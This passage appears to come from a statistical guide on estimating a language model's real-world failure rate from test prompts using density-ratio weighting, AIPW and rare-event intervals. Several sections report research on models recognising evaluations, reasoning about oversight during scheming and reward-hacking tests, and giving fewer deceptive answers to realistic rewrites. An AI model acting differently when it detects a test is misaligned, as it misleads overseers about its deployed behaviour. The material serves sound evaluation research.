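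A supervised projection keeps the features that predict failure. In the extreme case, the developer estimates the density ratio using only the outcome model's prediction μ̂(x). If the predictions are right, they are all the ratio needs, because prompts with the same chance of failure are interchangeable for estimating θ. If they are wrong, the ratio cannot correct for differences between prompts with the same prediction. Errors in the outcome model then also affect the weights, which removes much of the benefit of combining the two. A projection that separates live prompts from evaluation prompts has the opposite problem of keeping every difference between the samples, including those unrelated to failure.

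Topic clusters are cruder but easier to inspect. The developer groups the pooled embeddings and divides each cluster's share of live prompts by its share of evaluation prompts to get its ratio. The ratio's relative error is about 14% for a cluster with 50 evaluation prompts and 45% for one with five. Clusters that are too broad cause larger errors. If ordinary and sensitive prompts shared a cluster in the three-type example, the weighting estimate would be 617 per 100,000, more than ten times the true rate, because sensitive prompts make up 60% of that cluster's evaluation prompts but only 3% of its traffic.

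People can also define the groups by hand. In *Mandoline* (2021), users write short functions that mark slices of the data they expect to matter, and the method estimates the density ratio from these slices instead of the raw features. Hand-written slices are often noisy, correlated and incomplete, so the method also models the relationships between them. It beat standard ratio estimators on language and image tasks. The idea is still useful, especially because a language model can now apply a written definition such as "asks about a medicine dose" to every prompt. However, the method can miss differences that nobody thought to write a slice for.

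### Choosing among the candidates

A developer can compare these options without using the failure labels. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List the candidates in advance. For example, try 15 and 50 principal components, 30 and 100 clusters, and a set of hand-defined slices, each with a logistic classifier and one direct method.
2. Set aside some prompts from both samples, keeping prompts that share a template together. Unlike cross-fitting, this comparison needs held-out live prompts as well.
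3. Fit each candidate on the remaining prompts and recalibrate it there. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* scales its ratios using training predictions only, so that their average on held-out evaluation prompts is still a real check. It should be close to 1. With the true ratios and 1,000 held-out prompts in the example, it would usually fall between 0.88 and 1.12.
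4. For each set of features, choose the estimator with the lowest held-out loss, which is the average of log(1 + ŵ) over evaluation prompts plus the average of log(1 + 1/ŵ) over live prompts. This loss is not suitable for comparing different sets of features. Adding any feature that separates the two samples can lower it, even if that feature is irrelevant to failure.
5. Compare the different sets of features by balance instead. Use one fixed list of checks for all of them, such as topic, length, language and the score of a safety classifier. For each, calculate the weighted evaluation average minus the live average, and divide by the standard deviation among live prompts.
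6. Convert the remaining imbalances into failures. Analysts often accept a standardised difference of 0.1, but in the example an error of that size in the share of adversarial prompts would add about 32 per 100,000 to the weighting estimate. A direct test is to compare the weighted average of μ̂ on held-out evaluation prompts with its average on live prompts. With the first outcome model and the wrong ratios from the earlier table, these would be 119 and 82 per 100,000, a clear sign that something is wrong.
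7. Among the candidates that pass, prefer the one with the fewest features, and refit it inside each fold of the cross-fitting. Calculate the failure rate with the other passing candidates as well. If their estimates disagree by more than their standard errors can explain, the choice of features is affecting the answer, and the developer should report the whole range.

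## Whether evaluation prompts overlap enough with real traffic

Weighting depends on evaluation prompts that resemble live ones, and a hand-written test set may contain very few. Prompts from some widely used tests can almost always be told apart from real traffic. Part of that difference may be unrelated to failure, and a developer can ignore that part, but this is hard to confirm without more evaluation prompts that resemble live ones.

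### Why extra features reduce overlap

Most theory for AIPW requires strict overlap, a stronger version of the overlap assumption. For the deployment failure rate, this means that the density ratio w(x) never exceeds some fixed number B. The ratio doesn't need a positive lower bound, because evaluation prompts that never occur in deployment waste labels but do no other harm.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how much a limit like this implies. They study treatment effects, but their argument carries over. Take any feature g(x) of a prompt. The difference between its live and evaluation averages is

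E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = E_P[(w − 1)(g − E_P[g])]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of g among evaluation prompts multiplied by the square root of E_P[(w − 1)²]. That last average equals E_P[w²] − 1, and E_P[w²] equals E_Q[w], which cannot exceed B. Applying this to the direction in which the two average embeddings differ gives

distance between the average embeddings ≤ √(λ(B − 1))

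where λ is the variance of the evaluation embeddings in the direction in which they vary most.

If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, λ is 1 however many coordinates there are, so the total distance between the averages has a fixed limit, which is 3 when B = 10. A difference spread evenly over 15 coordinates can then be at most 0.77 standard deviations in each. The limit falls to 0.11 over 768 coordinates and 0.05 over 3,072. A similar limit applies to differences of any kind, because the KL divergence is at most log B, or 2.3 nats when B = 10. The average amount that each coordinate adds to the divergence must therefore approach zero as coordinates are added. This is hard to believe of a test set built by choosing prompts for their topic, difficulty and format.

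D'Amour and colleagues describe two cases in which overlap can hold even with many features. In the first, the features are strongly correlated, so λ grows with their number and the limit does not tighten. For example, if nearly all the variation in a 768-number embedding lies in a few directions, the embedding behaves like a much shorter one. In the second, selection depends only on a simple summary of the prompt. If developers had drawn prompts at random within each topic, overlap in topics would guarantee overlap in everything else. But if the people writing test prompts have a distinctive style, selection also depends on style, and overlap in topics is not enough.

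### Two Gaussian clouds

Suppose the evaluation embeddings and the live embeddings each form a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the centres are D apart. The best possible classifier has an AUC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Let z be a prompt's position along the line from the evaluation centre to the live centre. Then

w = exp(Dz − D²/2) and E_P[w²] = exp(D²)

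so the effective sample size is n/exp(D²).

| Distance between centres, D | Shift in each of 768 independent coordinates | Best AUC | Effective sample from 5,000 prompts | Evaluation prompts beyond the live centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 1,839 | 793 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 92 | 114 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.98 | under 1 | 7 |

The last column helps explain the collapse. Half of all live prompts lie beyond the live centre, and at D = 3 only about seven evaluation prompts represent them. A shift of 0.11 standard deviations in any one coordinate would be barely visible on a graph.

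Better estimates of the density ratio cannot fix this. At D = 3 the KL divergence is 4.5 nats, well below the 20 or so at which classifiers start to give badly wrong ratios. A developer could get every ratio right and still have almost no usable data. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², would also overstate how much data is usable. For a sample of 5,000 it would typically give a figure in the tens, because the sample is unlikely to include the very rare prompts with the largest ratios.

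Even at D = 1, the evaluation prompts and live traffic are too far apart to estimate rare failure rates precisely. If every live prompt had the same 58 in 100,000 chance of failure, an effective sample of 1,839 would give a standard error of 56 per 100,000, about as large as the rate itself. At D = 2, the standard error would be about 250 per 100,000.

Gaussian clouds are a harsh example because the ratio of their densities has no maximum whenever their centres differ. They therefore violate strict overlap, and D'Amour and colleagues leave them out of their paper for that reason. In the three-type example, the best classifier has an AUC of 0.89 and the effective sample size is 1,062. Gaussian clouds with the same AUC would give about 230. An AUC of 0.9 is therefore a bad sign, but AUC alone does not determine the effective sample size.

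### How easily a model can recognise a test

A bound on the effective sample size requires no estimate of the density ratio and no assumption about its shape. Let R be any region of prompt space, and let 1_R be 1 inside it and 0 outside. Then

Q(R) = E_P[w 1_R] ≤ √(E_P[w²] P(R))

again by Cauchy–Schwarz, and rearranging gives

E_P[w²] ≥ Q(R)² / P(R)

The effective sample is therefore at most n P(R)/Q(R)². If a region holds most of the live prompts but few of the evaluation prompts, the effective sample must be small. In the three-type example, using the region of ordinary prompts, the bound divides n by 0.97²/0.20, or 4.70, close to the exact divisor of 4.71. The bound can also be very loose. For the Gaussian clouds at D = 3, using the region beyond the live centre gives an upper bound of 27, while the true effective sample is under 1.

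Any classifier that separates live from evaluation data provides such a region. In their work on simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 complete trajectories (the prompt, the response and any steps in between) that GPT-5.2 had generated, and asked it whether each was real production traffic or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of about 300,000 production trajectories as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for the traditional test suites.

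If R is everything the detector classified as real traffic, then Q(R) is 94.62%, and P(R) is the share of a given test suite that the detector misclassified as real traffic.

| Test suite | Trajectories | Classified as evaluation | Upper limit on effective sample from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof QA (internal question answering) | 360 | 98.89% | 62 |
| MonorepoBench (internal coding tasks) | 809 | 99.51% | 27 |
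| AIME (competition mathematics) | about 1,000 | 99.93% | 4 |
| Tests of a model's tendency to scheme | about 10,000 | 99.99% | under 1 |

Two more suites, SWE-Bench (a public coding test) and a set of reward-hacking tests, had no trajectories in R. For OpenAI-Proof QA, the least detectable suite, the effective sample is at most about 1.2% of the nominal size. That limit is estimated from only four unrecognised trajectories out of 360, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%.

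Trimming, a common response to poor overlap, would leave an estimate that covers only a small part of live traffic. The developer drops the live prompts that have too few counterparts in the evaluation set and estimates the failure rate on the rest. D'Amour and colleagues warn that this discards most of the data when a classifier can separate the two groups well. Suppose the developer keeps only live trajectories with a density ratio of 10 or less. These could include all of the 5.4% that the detector flagged. Those in R could add at most 11% of live traffic, which is ten times R's 1.1% share of the evaluation data. The estimate would therefore cover at most about 16% of live traffic. That traffic would also be unusual. According to Williams and colleagues, the production conversations that the detector flagged were largely users informally testing the model or asking for help with school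 assignments.

The detector classified whole trajectories, so these figures are not directly bounds for prompts. If the same model writes the responses under the same settings, the response cancels out of the density ratio, just as judge scores did earlier, and the bound applies to the full prompt as well. This is a reasonable approximation for question answering. In coding tests, the output of an artificial tool environment may reveal that it is a test even when the prompt doesn't. Regenerating responses does not seem to cause the difference, since the detector flagged 5.12% of real conversations with new responses written by GPT-5.2, close to the rate for untouched traffic.

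A developer would also choose which tests to reweight, and would not use competition mathematics to estimate the rate of harassment in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are a more natural starting point, but this experiment did not include them. They come from real users, so they would probably be much harder for a detector to recognise as tests. The detector's written reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious cues of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

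### Distances between benchmarks and real queries

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measured the gap using prompts alone. It compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur represented each text by its word frequencies and by a sentence embedding of 384 numbers. The average similarity within the benchmarks was 0.18 for word frequencies and 0.19 for embeddings. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, it was 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high.

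The benchmarks cover a narrower range of subjects than users do, but average similarity is a poor measure of overlap. Real queries are so varied that two picked at random might be no more alike than a real query and a benchmark prompt. Kaur also calculated distances between whole distributions, which ranged from 0.014 to 0.020 between benchmarks and traffic, and from 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks. AdvBench and HarmBench are therefore about as far from each other as either is from real traffic, so it is hard to attribute the distance from traffic to anything special about real users.

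LMSYS-Chat-1M also mostly represents ordinary use. Kaur stresses that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks, and says no large public collection of attack traffic exists to check this. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have a commercial interest in showing the limits of public benchmarks, but the datasets are public, so others can repeat the measurement.

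The same paper gives a formula for the information lost when prompts share a template. If prompts come in families of m, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 5,000 prompts are worth about 1,470, before any weighting.

### Which differences matter

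The best argument against all this pessimism is that a difference between the two sets matters only if it is related to failure. Suppose the failure function depends on the prompt only through some summary r(x), such as its topic and the kind of help requested. Then

θ = E_P[w_r(X) Y], where w_r(x) = Q(r(x)) / P(r(x))

and overlap is needed only in the summary. D'Amour and colleagues make this point about treatment effects. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) draws the lesson that modelling the outcome becomes more important when there are many features. It calls the idea conceptually straightforward but adds that the theory and methods to go with it are missing.

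Leaving out a feature that doesn't affect failure can greatly increase the effective sample. Suppose that in the three-type example, 99% of evaluation prompts have an exam-style layout and only 1% of live prompts do, regardless of type. Including layout in the density ratio reduces the effective sample from 1,062 to about 11. If layout has no effect on failure, the developer can leave it out and keep the effective sample at 1,062.

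Leaving out a feature can make overlap look better but never worse. The ratio for the remaining features is an average of the full ratios, and averaging cannot increase E_P[w²]. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* uses this quantity, calculated from a numerical representation of the text, as its measure of overlap. A good score can mean that the evaluation prompts resemble real traffic, or that the representation has lost whatever distinguishes them.

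If layout affects the failure rate, leaving it out biases the estimate. Suppose the model fails half as often on each type of prompt in an ordinary layout as in an exam-style one, and the failure rates given earlier are those for the exam style. The true rate is then about 29 per 100,000, but an estimate that ignores layout is still 58. The developer could hardly detect this bias from the evaluation labels, because only 50 of the 5,000 evaluation prompts have an ordinary layout. Those 50 would produce about 2.7 failures on average if layout made no difference and 1.3 if it halved the failure rate, and no test can reliably tell those apart.

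The developer can instead experiment by rewriting the same prompts to look like real use and comparing the responses. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* with 371 role-play prompts designed to elicit deception. They scored each prompt with a probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate how much the prompt resembles real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of every prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. Six models then answered both the original and the rewritten prompts. On average, the share of deceptive responses fell by about 25 percentage points, and honest responses and refusals each rose by about 13, though the smallest model's rates barely changed.

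These shifts are large, but the rewriting probably changed more than the appearance of the prompts. One original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the rewritten version, a user asks for advice on how to spread them. These are different tasks, and a model could reasonably respond to them differently even if it didn't recognise either as a test. The probe also classified only 26% of the rewritten prompts as resembling real use, up from 15%, so realism is unlikely to explain the whole change in behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of evaluations with similar production settings, described earlier, is a better reason for concern.

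GPT-5.2's reasoning provides some evidence on when it matters that a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues counted how often the model reasoned about the oversight process while working on a task, which they call metagaming. It did so in 0.12% of production trajectories, 62% of those from scheming tests and 76% of those from reward-hacking tests. The rate was only 0.84% on OpenAI-Proof QA and 1.5% on AIME, even though the detector recognised nearly all of both as tests. A model can evidently identify a test when asked without reasoning much about oversight while working on it. Ignoring layout therefore seems defensible for something like factual errors in question answering, but much riskier for deception or reward hacking, where the tests themselves prompt the model to reason about oversight.

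### The closest test of the method

Guerdan and colleagues come closest to testing AIPW as a developer would use it. Knowing how they got the results described earlier helps in judging whether the method would work with less overlap.

The researchers embedded the texts with MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model, and reduced the embeddings to 15 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar texts close together. They chose 15 because further dimensions correlated little with either the ratings or membership of the target sample, and the results were stable from 12 upwards. A small neural network learned the weights by minimising the Riesz loss, the least-squares objective from the previous section, adjusted for ratings that people never completed. A random forest predicted the ratings. They used five folds and ran 40 trials for each setting.

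They also built a third, fully synthetic dataset with five yes-or-no features and 2,500 observations per sample, so that the true weights were known. They mainly compared their method with PPI++ and RePPI, a related method that first learns to convert a judge's scores into predicted human ratings. Neither PPI++ nor RePPI corrects for distribution shift. The table shows averages over all conditions.

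| | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Coverage, RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Coverage, AIPW with Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Average error, RePPI | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Average error, AIPW with Riesz loss | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Interval width, RePPI | 0.19 | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| Interval width, AIPW with Riesz loss | 0.28 | 1.68 | 0.09 |

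AIPW has better coverage than RePPI partly because its errors are smaller and partly because its intervals are wider, by 24% on PRISM and 80% on DICES. AIPW's intervals also stayed valid under stronger sampling bias than RePPI's did. Across the range of missing ratings tested, AIPW's intervals stayed valid only when the covariate shift was moderate.

Even the larger shifts in this study may be mild compared with the gap between a safety test and real traffic. The two PRISM samples come from one collection, in which people talked to chatbots through the same interface, so neither sample had an exam-style layout that set it apart. The researchers also controlled the shift by mixing target conversations into the labelled sample. If a share ζ of the labelled conversations comes from the target distribution, no density ratio for the conversations can exceed 1/ζ, which guarantees overlap. With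 a share of 20%, for example, the ratio is at most 5.

A developer could do the same by labelling some live prompts. If 250 of the 5,000 labelled prompts came from real traffic, no ratio could exceed 20, and the effective sample would be at least 250. The 250 live prompts would provide that much on their own, so any gain from the other 4,750 depends on how much they resemble real traffic.

AIPW's coverage also depended on the quality of the judge. The researchers simulated judges on PRISM and DICES by adding controlled errors to the ratings, and AIPW's intervals were valid when the simulated scores had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the ratings. Real language models had lower correlations on DICES, 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. AIPW still had much better coverage than RePPI with every judge, and its coverage was better with more accurate judges. The judge's quality should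 have had little effect on coverage if the weights were accurate enough by themselves, so this dependence suggests that they were not.

One of the tuning choices also relied on information that a developer preparing a release wouldn't have. Guerdan and colleagues tried networks of two sizes and reported results for the smaller one, partly because it improved coverage across different amounts of shift. They could measure coverage because they knew the true average. Without it, a developer might choose the other network.

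No published study appears to have used AIPW to forecast a language model's failure rate from evaluation prompts and then checked the forecast against live traffic. The closest work is in medicine, where Ulichney and Coston tested a related estimator on eICU, a database of intensive-care records. The estimator tracked a prediction model's true error in a new setting better than methods that corrected for only covariate shift or only missing outcomes. However, hospital records consist largely of measurements that doctors chose to take, and they have far fewer dimensions than text. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with production rates, but they made their forecasts by replaying real conversations, which requires no density ratios.

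## Checking the estimate before reporting it

The AIPW formula gives an estimate even when the data can't support one. A developer can catch many faults with quick checks, most of which need no new labels. The checks below start with the data and the weights, because there is no point in calculating an interval from wrong weights. For a rare failure, the most important check is to count the failures behind each part of the estimate.

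### Checks on the weights

**Processing.** The evaluation prompts and the live prompts should have gone through the same software. A logging system might remove personal details from live prompts or cut long ones short, while the evaluation prompts stay intact. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how this kind of difference can mislead importance weighting. It tests a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. When the mix of customers changed, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) with an error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a simulated database fault set the activity in half the records to zero, reweighting had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated active customers with missing data as inactive.

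Later checks on the weights would not reveal this fault, because the weights correctly match the features as recorded. A developer can test for it by passing some evaluation prompts through the live logging system and training a classifier to tell the processed copies from the originals. If the fault is absent, the classifier should do no better than chance.

**Average weight.** The true density ratio averages 1 over the evaluation distribution. In the three-type example, with the correct ratios and 5,000 prompts, the sample average would usually fall between 0.95 and 1.05. An average far outside this range is a sign of a scaling mistake or a badly calibrated classifier. The developer has to check the average before self-normalising, which forces it to be 1. This check does not detect errors that cancel out in the average. For example, the incorrect ratios from earlier (4.6, 0.263 and 0.002)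 also average 1, but they inflate the weighting estimate by 49 per 100,000.

**Balance.** The same identity holds for any feature h(x) of the prompt:

E_P[w(X) h(X)] = E_Q[h(X)]

The average weight is the case where h is always 1. The most useful features to check are those that were not used to fit the weights, such as the number of earlier turns in the conversation, because some methods force the features they use to balance. If the developer had labels for prompt type, the incorrect ratios would clearly fail the check, since they overstate the share of sensitive traffic by 5 percentage points. Multiplying that excess by the 1% failure rate accounts for nearly all of the error of 49 per 100,000. Converting an imbalance into failures in this way is a better guide than a significance test, because about one in 20 features will look significantly unbalanced by chance. Balance checks cannot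 detect differences in anything unmeasured.

The developer should check how much of the total weight the largest single weight accounts for, and how heavy the upper tail is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes a standard measure of the tail, the shape parameter k̂ of a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the largest weights. A higher k̂ means a heavier tail. If k̂ is below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but smoothing the largest weights still gives usable estimates. Above 0.7, neither the estimate nor its standard error is reliable. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a newer limit on k̂, min(1 − 1/log₁₀S, 0.7), where S is the number of weights. This limit is slightly stricter for small samples. It is 0.67 for a fold of 1,000 prompts and 0.7 for all 5,000.

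*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* also recommends checking the tail of the weight multiplied by the outcome. In the three-type example, neither this check nor the check on the weights alone gives a warning in most samples. No prompt has more than 0.1% of the total weight, and if no ordinary prompt fails, the largest product of weight and outcome is 0.097. A single ordinary failure would raise the largest product to 4.85.

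The **effective sample size** in the example is 1,062, or 21% of the 5,000 prompts. A high percentage shows only that the weights are fairly even. If the developer set every ratio to 1, the effective sample size would be 100% of the prompts, and the estimate would be the raw evaluation rate.

### Counting the failures behind each part

The estimate is poor even though the weights are exactly right and the effective sample size of 21% looks healthy for a large shift. Its accuracy also depends on how many failures the developer observes in each part of the traffic. The table shows what the 5,000 evaluation prompts would typically provide. Its last column gives a one-sided 95% limit for each type separately.

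| Type | Evaluation prompts | Expected failures | Added to the weighting estimate by one failure (per 100,000) | Upper limit on contribution if the count is 0, 15 or 250 (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 0.2 | 97 | 291 |
| Sensitive | 1,500 | 15 | 1.9 | 45 |
| Adversarial | 2,500 | 250 | 0.04 | 11 |

The weighting estimate has the same problem the AIPW estimate had earlier. It is about 39 per 100,000 if no ordinary prompt fails, which has an 82% chance, and about 136 if exactly one does. It is close to the true rate of 58 only if the other counts are unusual.

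The upper limit for ordinary prompts comes from the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If none of m independent prompts fails, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 3/m. A group that makes up a share q of live traffic could therefore contribute as much as 3q/m to θ. For ordinary prompts, this gives the 291 per 100,000 in the table.

Kaur also gives a formula for how much a test with no failures should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. Suppose a developer wants to know whether ordinary prompts fail 0.04% of the time or only 0.02%. Seeing no failures in 1,000 ordinary prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.82, which is very little evidence for the lower rate. Halving the odds would take about 3,500 ordinary prompts without a failure.

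Increasing the effective sample size would not fix this. If the evaluation set had 30% ordinary prompts and 20% sensitive ones, the effective sample size would rise to 32%, but the expected number of ordinary failures would rise only to 0.3. The chance of seeing none would still be 74%.

Real prompts have no type labels, so the developer must form groups from topics or from bands of the estimated density ratio. For each group, the developer records the share of live traffic and the numbers of evaluation prompts and failures. A single summary, such as an effective number of failures, (Σŵ Y)²/Σ(ŵ Y)², is a poor substitute for these figures. In the example, it equals 27 when no ordinary prompt fails and 2 when one does, so the estimate looks more reliable when the most important failures are missing.

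### Intervals for rare failures

As shown earlier, when no ordinary prompt fails, a normal interval runs from 24 to 54 per 100,000 and misses the true rate. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which studies importance weighting for online advertising, explains that normal intervals can fail when a few samples from poorly covered regions get very high weights, because the estimate then approaches a normal distribution too slowly.

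For an unweighted proportion, the exact binomial interval always reaches its nominal coverage, although *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) finds it wider than the normal interval and the Wilson interval, a common refinement of the normal one. A developer can use the exact interval for a single group, where all the weights are about equal.

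For a weighted total, a gamma interval is a good choice. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, adapted it from earlier work by Fay and Feuer. Let c = ŵ(X)/n be the amount that a prompt adds to the estimate if it fails, and let c_max be the largest such amount. The developer calculates

y = Σ c Y and v = Σ c² Y

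The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y + c_max and variance v + c_max². The upper limit therefore allows for one more failure on the prompt with the largest weight.

With no ordinary failures, y is 39 and the interval runs from 26 to about 380 per 100,000. With one such failure, it runs from 16 to about 570. Both intervals contain the true rate, and over repeated samples more than 99% of such intervals would contain it. They are wide because the data contain very little information about ordinary prompts.

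Bayer and colleagues tested the gamma interval in simulated surveys. When cases were rare and concentrated among the people with the highest weights, coverage of two standard survey intervals fell below 60% in the most uneven samples. The gamma interval's coverage was at least 95% in every setting, but it was often two or three times as wide. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) uses the same approach for rare driving events, partly because a normal interval can extend below zero.

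The interval treats the weights as known, which Bayer and colleagues list as a limitation. It is also very sensitive to the largest weight. If one unusual prompt had an estimated ratio of 50, the upper limit would be at least 3,700 per 100,000. Dropping that prompt would narrow the interval, but the developer would have to allow for any failure rate in the traffic it represented.

The gamma interval applies to the weighting estimator. To adapt it to AIPW, we can rearrange the formula:

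θ̂_AIPW = (1/n) Σ_eval ŵ Y + [(1/N) Σ_live μ̂ − (1/n) Σ_eval ŵ μ̂]

The first term is the weighting estimate, and the bracket is a shift that depends only on the two fitted models. Adding that shift to both limits gives an approximate interval for AIPW. This interval does not account for errors in the fitted models, so it is not a guarantee.

### Stability across embeddings, folds and seeds

The developer should then repeat the whole calculation with different embeddings, random fold assignments and random seeds for the fitted models. Large changes between seeds mean that the models are unstable. The median over 20 or more fold assignments is a better summary than any one run. Large changes between embeddings suggest that the estimate depends on the choice of features.

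Folds also help find influential failures. With five folds and one ordinary failure, the weighting estimate is about 524 per 100,000 in the fold that contains the failure and 39 in each of the others. Removing the most influential failure and recalculating is a more direct check, and here it lowers the full estimate from 136 to 39.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run uses the same labels. If no ordinary prompt has failed, changing the seed won't add a failure to the labels, and the weighting estimate will be close to 39 every time. Different embeddings may also leave out the same important feature.

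### When even weights are still wrong

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives the clearest example of weights that passed the usual checks but still produced useless estimates. The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems: a base model, a copy with a different random seed, a larger model, the base model with a different system prompt, and a deliberately unhelpful version. It treated GPT-5's quality scores for every response as the truth and used a much cheaper model as the judge.

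The weighting method was meant to score each of the other systems using only the base model's responses. It weighted each response by the probability that the other system would write it, divided by the probability that the base model would. These weights compare distributions of responses to the same prompts, whereas a density ratio for estimating θ compares distributions of prompts.

For the three systems that differed from the base model, the raw weights had effective sample sizes below 1%. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights using the judge's scores, which raised the effective sample sizes to 82–95%. Estimates using the smoothed weights still ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because nearly equal weights give every system almost the same score as the base model.

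They also tested direct estimation, which generates new responses from each system and averages the judge's scores after calibrating them to GPT-5's. It ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.1% for the best doubly robust estimator, which added a weighted correction. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust estimator to do better, and concluded that the poor weights added noise instead of information.

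Some of these problems were specific to that study's setting. The copy of the base model should have had equal weights and an effective sample size near 100%, but its raw effective sample size was 26%, so the response probabilities from the model provider were unreliable. The study also had to weight responses, and the overlap between response distributions shrinks rapidly as responses get longer. The developer estimating θ does not need to weight responses. Finally, the study measured average quality, for which every response is informative.

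The lesson about smoothing does apply here, because evening out the weights raises the effective sample size without adding any data. Developers can also usefully adapt the test with the copied model by randomly splitting the evaluation set in half and estimating the density ratio between the halves. The true ratio is 1 for every prompt, so an effective sample size well below 100% on held-out prompts is due to estimation error.

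Landesberg and Narayan's coverage bound turns the earlier limit on effective sample size into a limit on the standard error. Take any region T that contains a share α of the target distribution and a share β of the labelled one. For a weighting estimator,

SE ≥ σ_T × α/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

where σ_T is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for a given input in T, and χ² measures how much the two distributions differ in shape within T. The proof starts from the variance of w(X)Y and keeps only the part due to randomness in the outcome within T. The average of w² over that region (counting it as zero elsewhere) is exactly α²(1 + χ²)/β.

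Applied to prompts, the bound shows why counting failures matters. For ordinary prompts in the example, α is 0.97, β is 0.20, χ² is 0 and σ_T is 0.014, so the standard error is at least 43 per 100,000. The actual figure is 44. For a rare failure, σ_T is about the square root of the failure rate, and dividing the bound by the group's contribution to θ gives roughly

relative standard error ≥ 1/√(expected failures in the group)

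With 0.2 expected failures, the standard error is at least 2.2 times the contribution being estimated. The same limit applies to the AIPW correction.

To check coverage, Landesberg and Narayan define a region that contains 90% of the target's responses and advise against weighting if it contains less than 70% of the logged responses. They set this threshold to detect differences of about 0.02 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, so it is far too lenient here. Even if 70% of the 5,000 evaluation prompts were ordinary, we would expect only 0.7 ordinary failures.

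### Auditing residuals on a few live responses

All the checks so far can pass even when the failure function differs between evaluation and deployment. Detecting that difference requires some labels from deployment. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 responses from each new setting and testing whether the average residual, the true label minus the prediction, is zero. In their experiment, the predictions passed for three systems and failed for the unhelpful one, where the average residual was −0.31 because the judge-based predictions made that system look much better than it was. When a system fails the test, they advise refitting the predictions with labels from that system or not reporting its score.

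The audit tests only the overall average, so errors in different groups can cancel. It also works badly for rare failures. In the three-type example, a sample of 200 live responses would contain 0.12 failures on average and would have an 89% chance of containing none. The audit could catch a gross error, since a true failure rate of 1% would produce at least one failure in the sample 87% of the time, but it could not distinguish a rate of 58 per 100,000 from 200 per 100,000.

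The usual t-test is misleading in this case. If no response fails, every residual is a small negative number, and because the residuals vary so little, the test makes the outcome model look biased. A t-test on 200 live responses would reject even a perfect outcome model about three times in four. The developer should instead use an exact test for counts to compare the number of failures with the sum of the predicted probabilities. The developer would need about 15,000 labelled live responses to have a good chance of detecting a true failure rate twice the predicted one.

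### Backtesting on a released model

A backtest runs the whole procedure on a model that is already deployed, then compares the estimate with the failure rate measured in live traffic. It can reveal errors in the weights, labels and assumptions together. It is also the only check here that shows whether the method has worked before on this developer's data.

Williams and colleagues provide a good template. Adapted to AIPW, the steps are:

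1. Choose a released model and collect its evaluation labels, along with unlabelled live prompts from before its release.
2. Fix the failure categories, features, estimator, time window and grading procedure before looking at the live failure rates.
3. Produce an estimate and an interval for each category.
4. Measure the live rates with the same grading procedure. A measured rate has its own error, which is about 8 per 100,000 for a true rate of 58 and a sample of 100,000 responses.
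5. Compare the errors with those of simpler methods, including the outcome model alone and the previous model's live rate.

Williams and colleagues describe errors as ratios, so estimates of twice and half the true rate are both off by a factor of 2. When a count might be zero, they estimate the failure rate from K failures in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1). For their main hypothesis tests, they score each predicted rate by how probable it makes the observed number of failures, which gives less weight to differences that could be due to chance.

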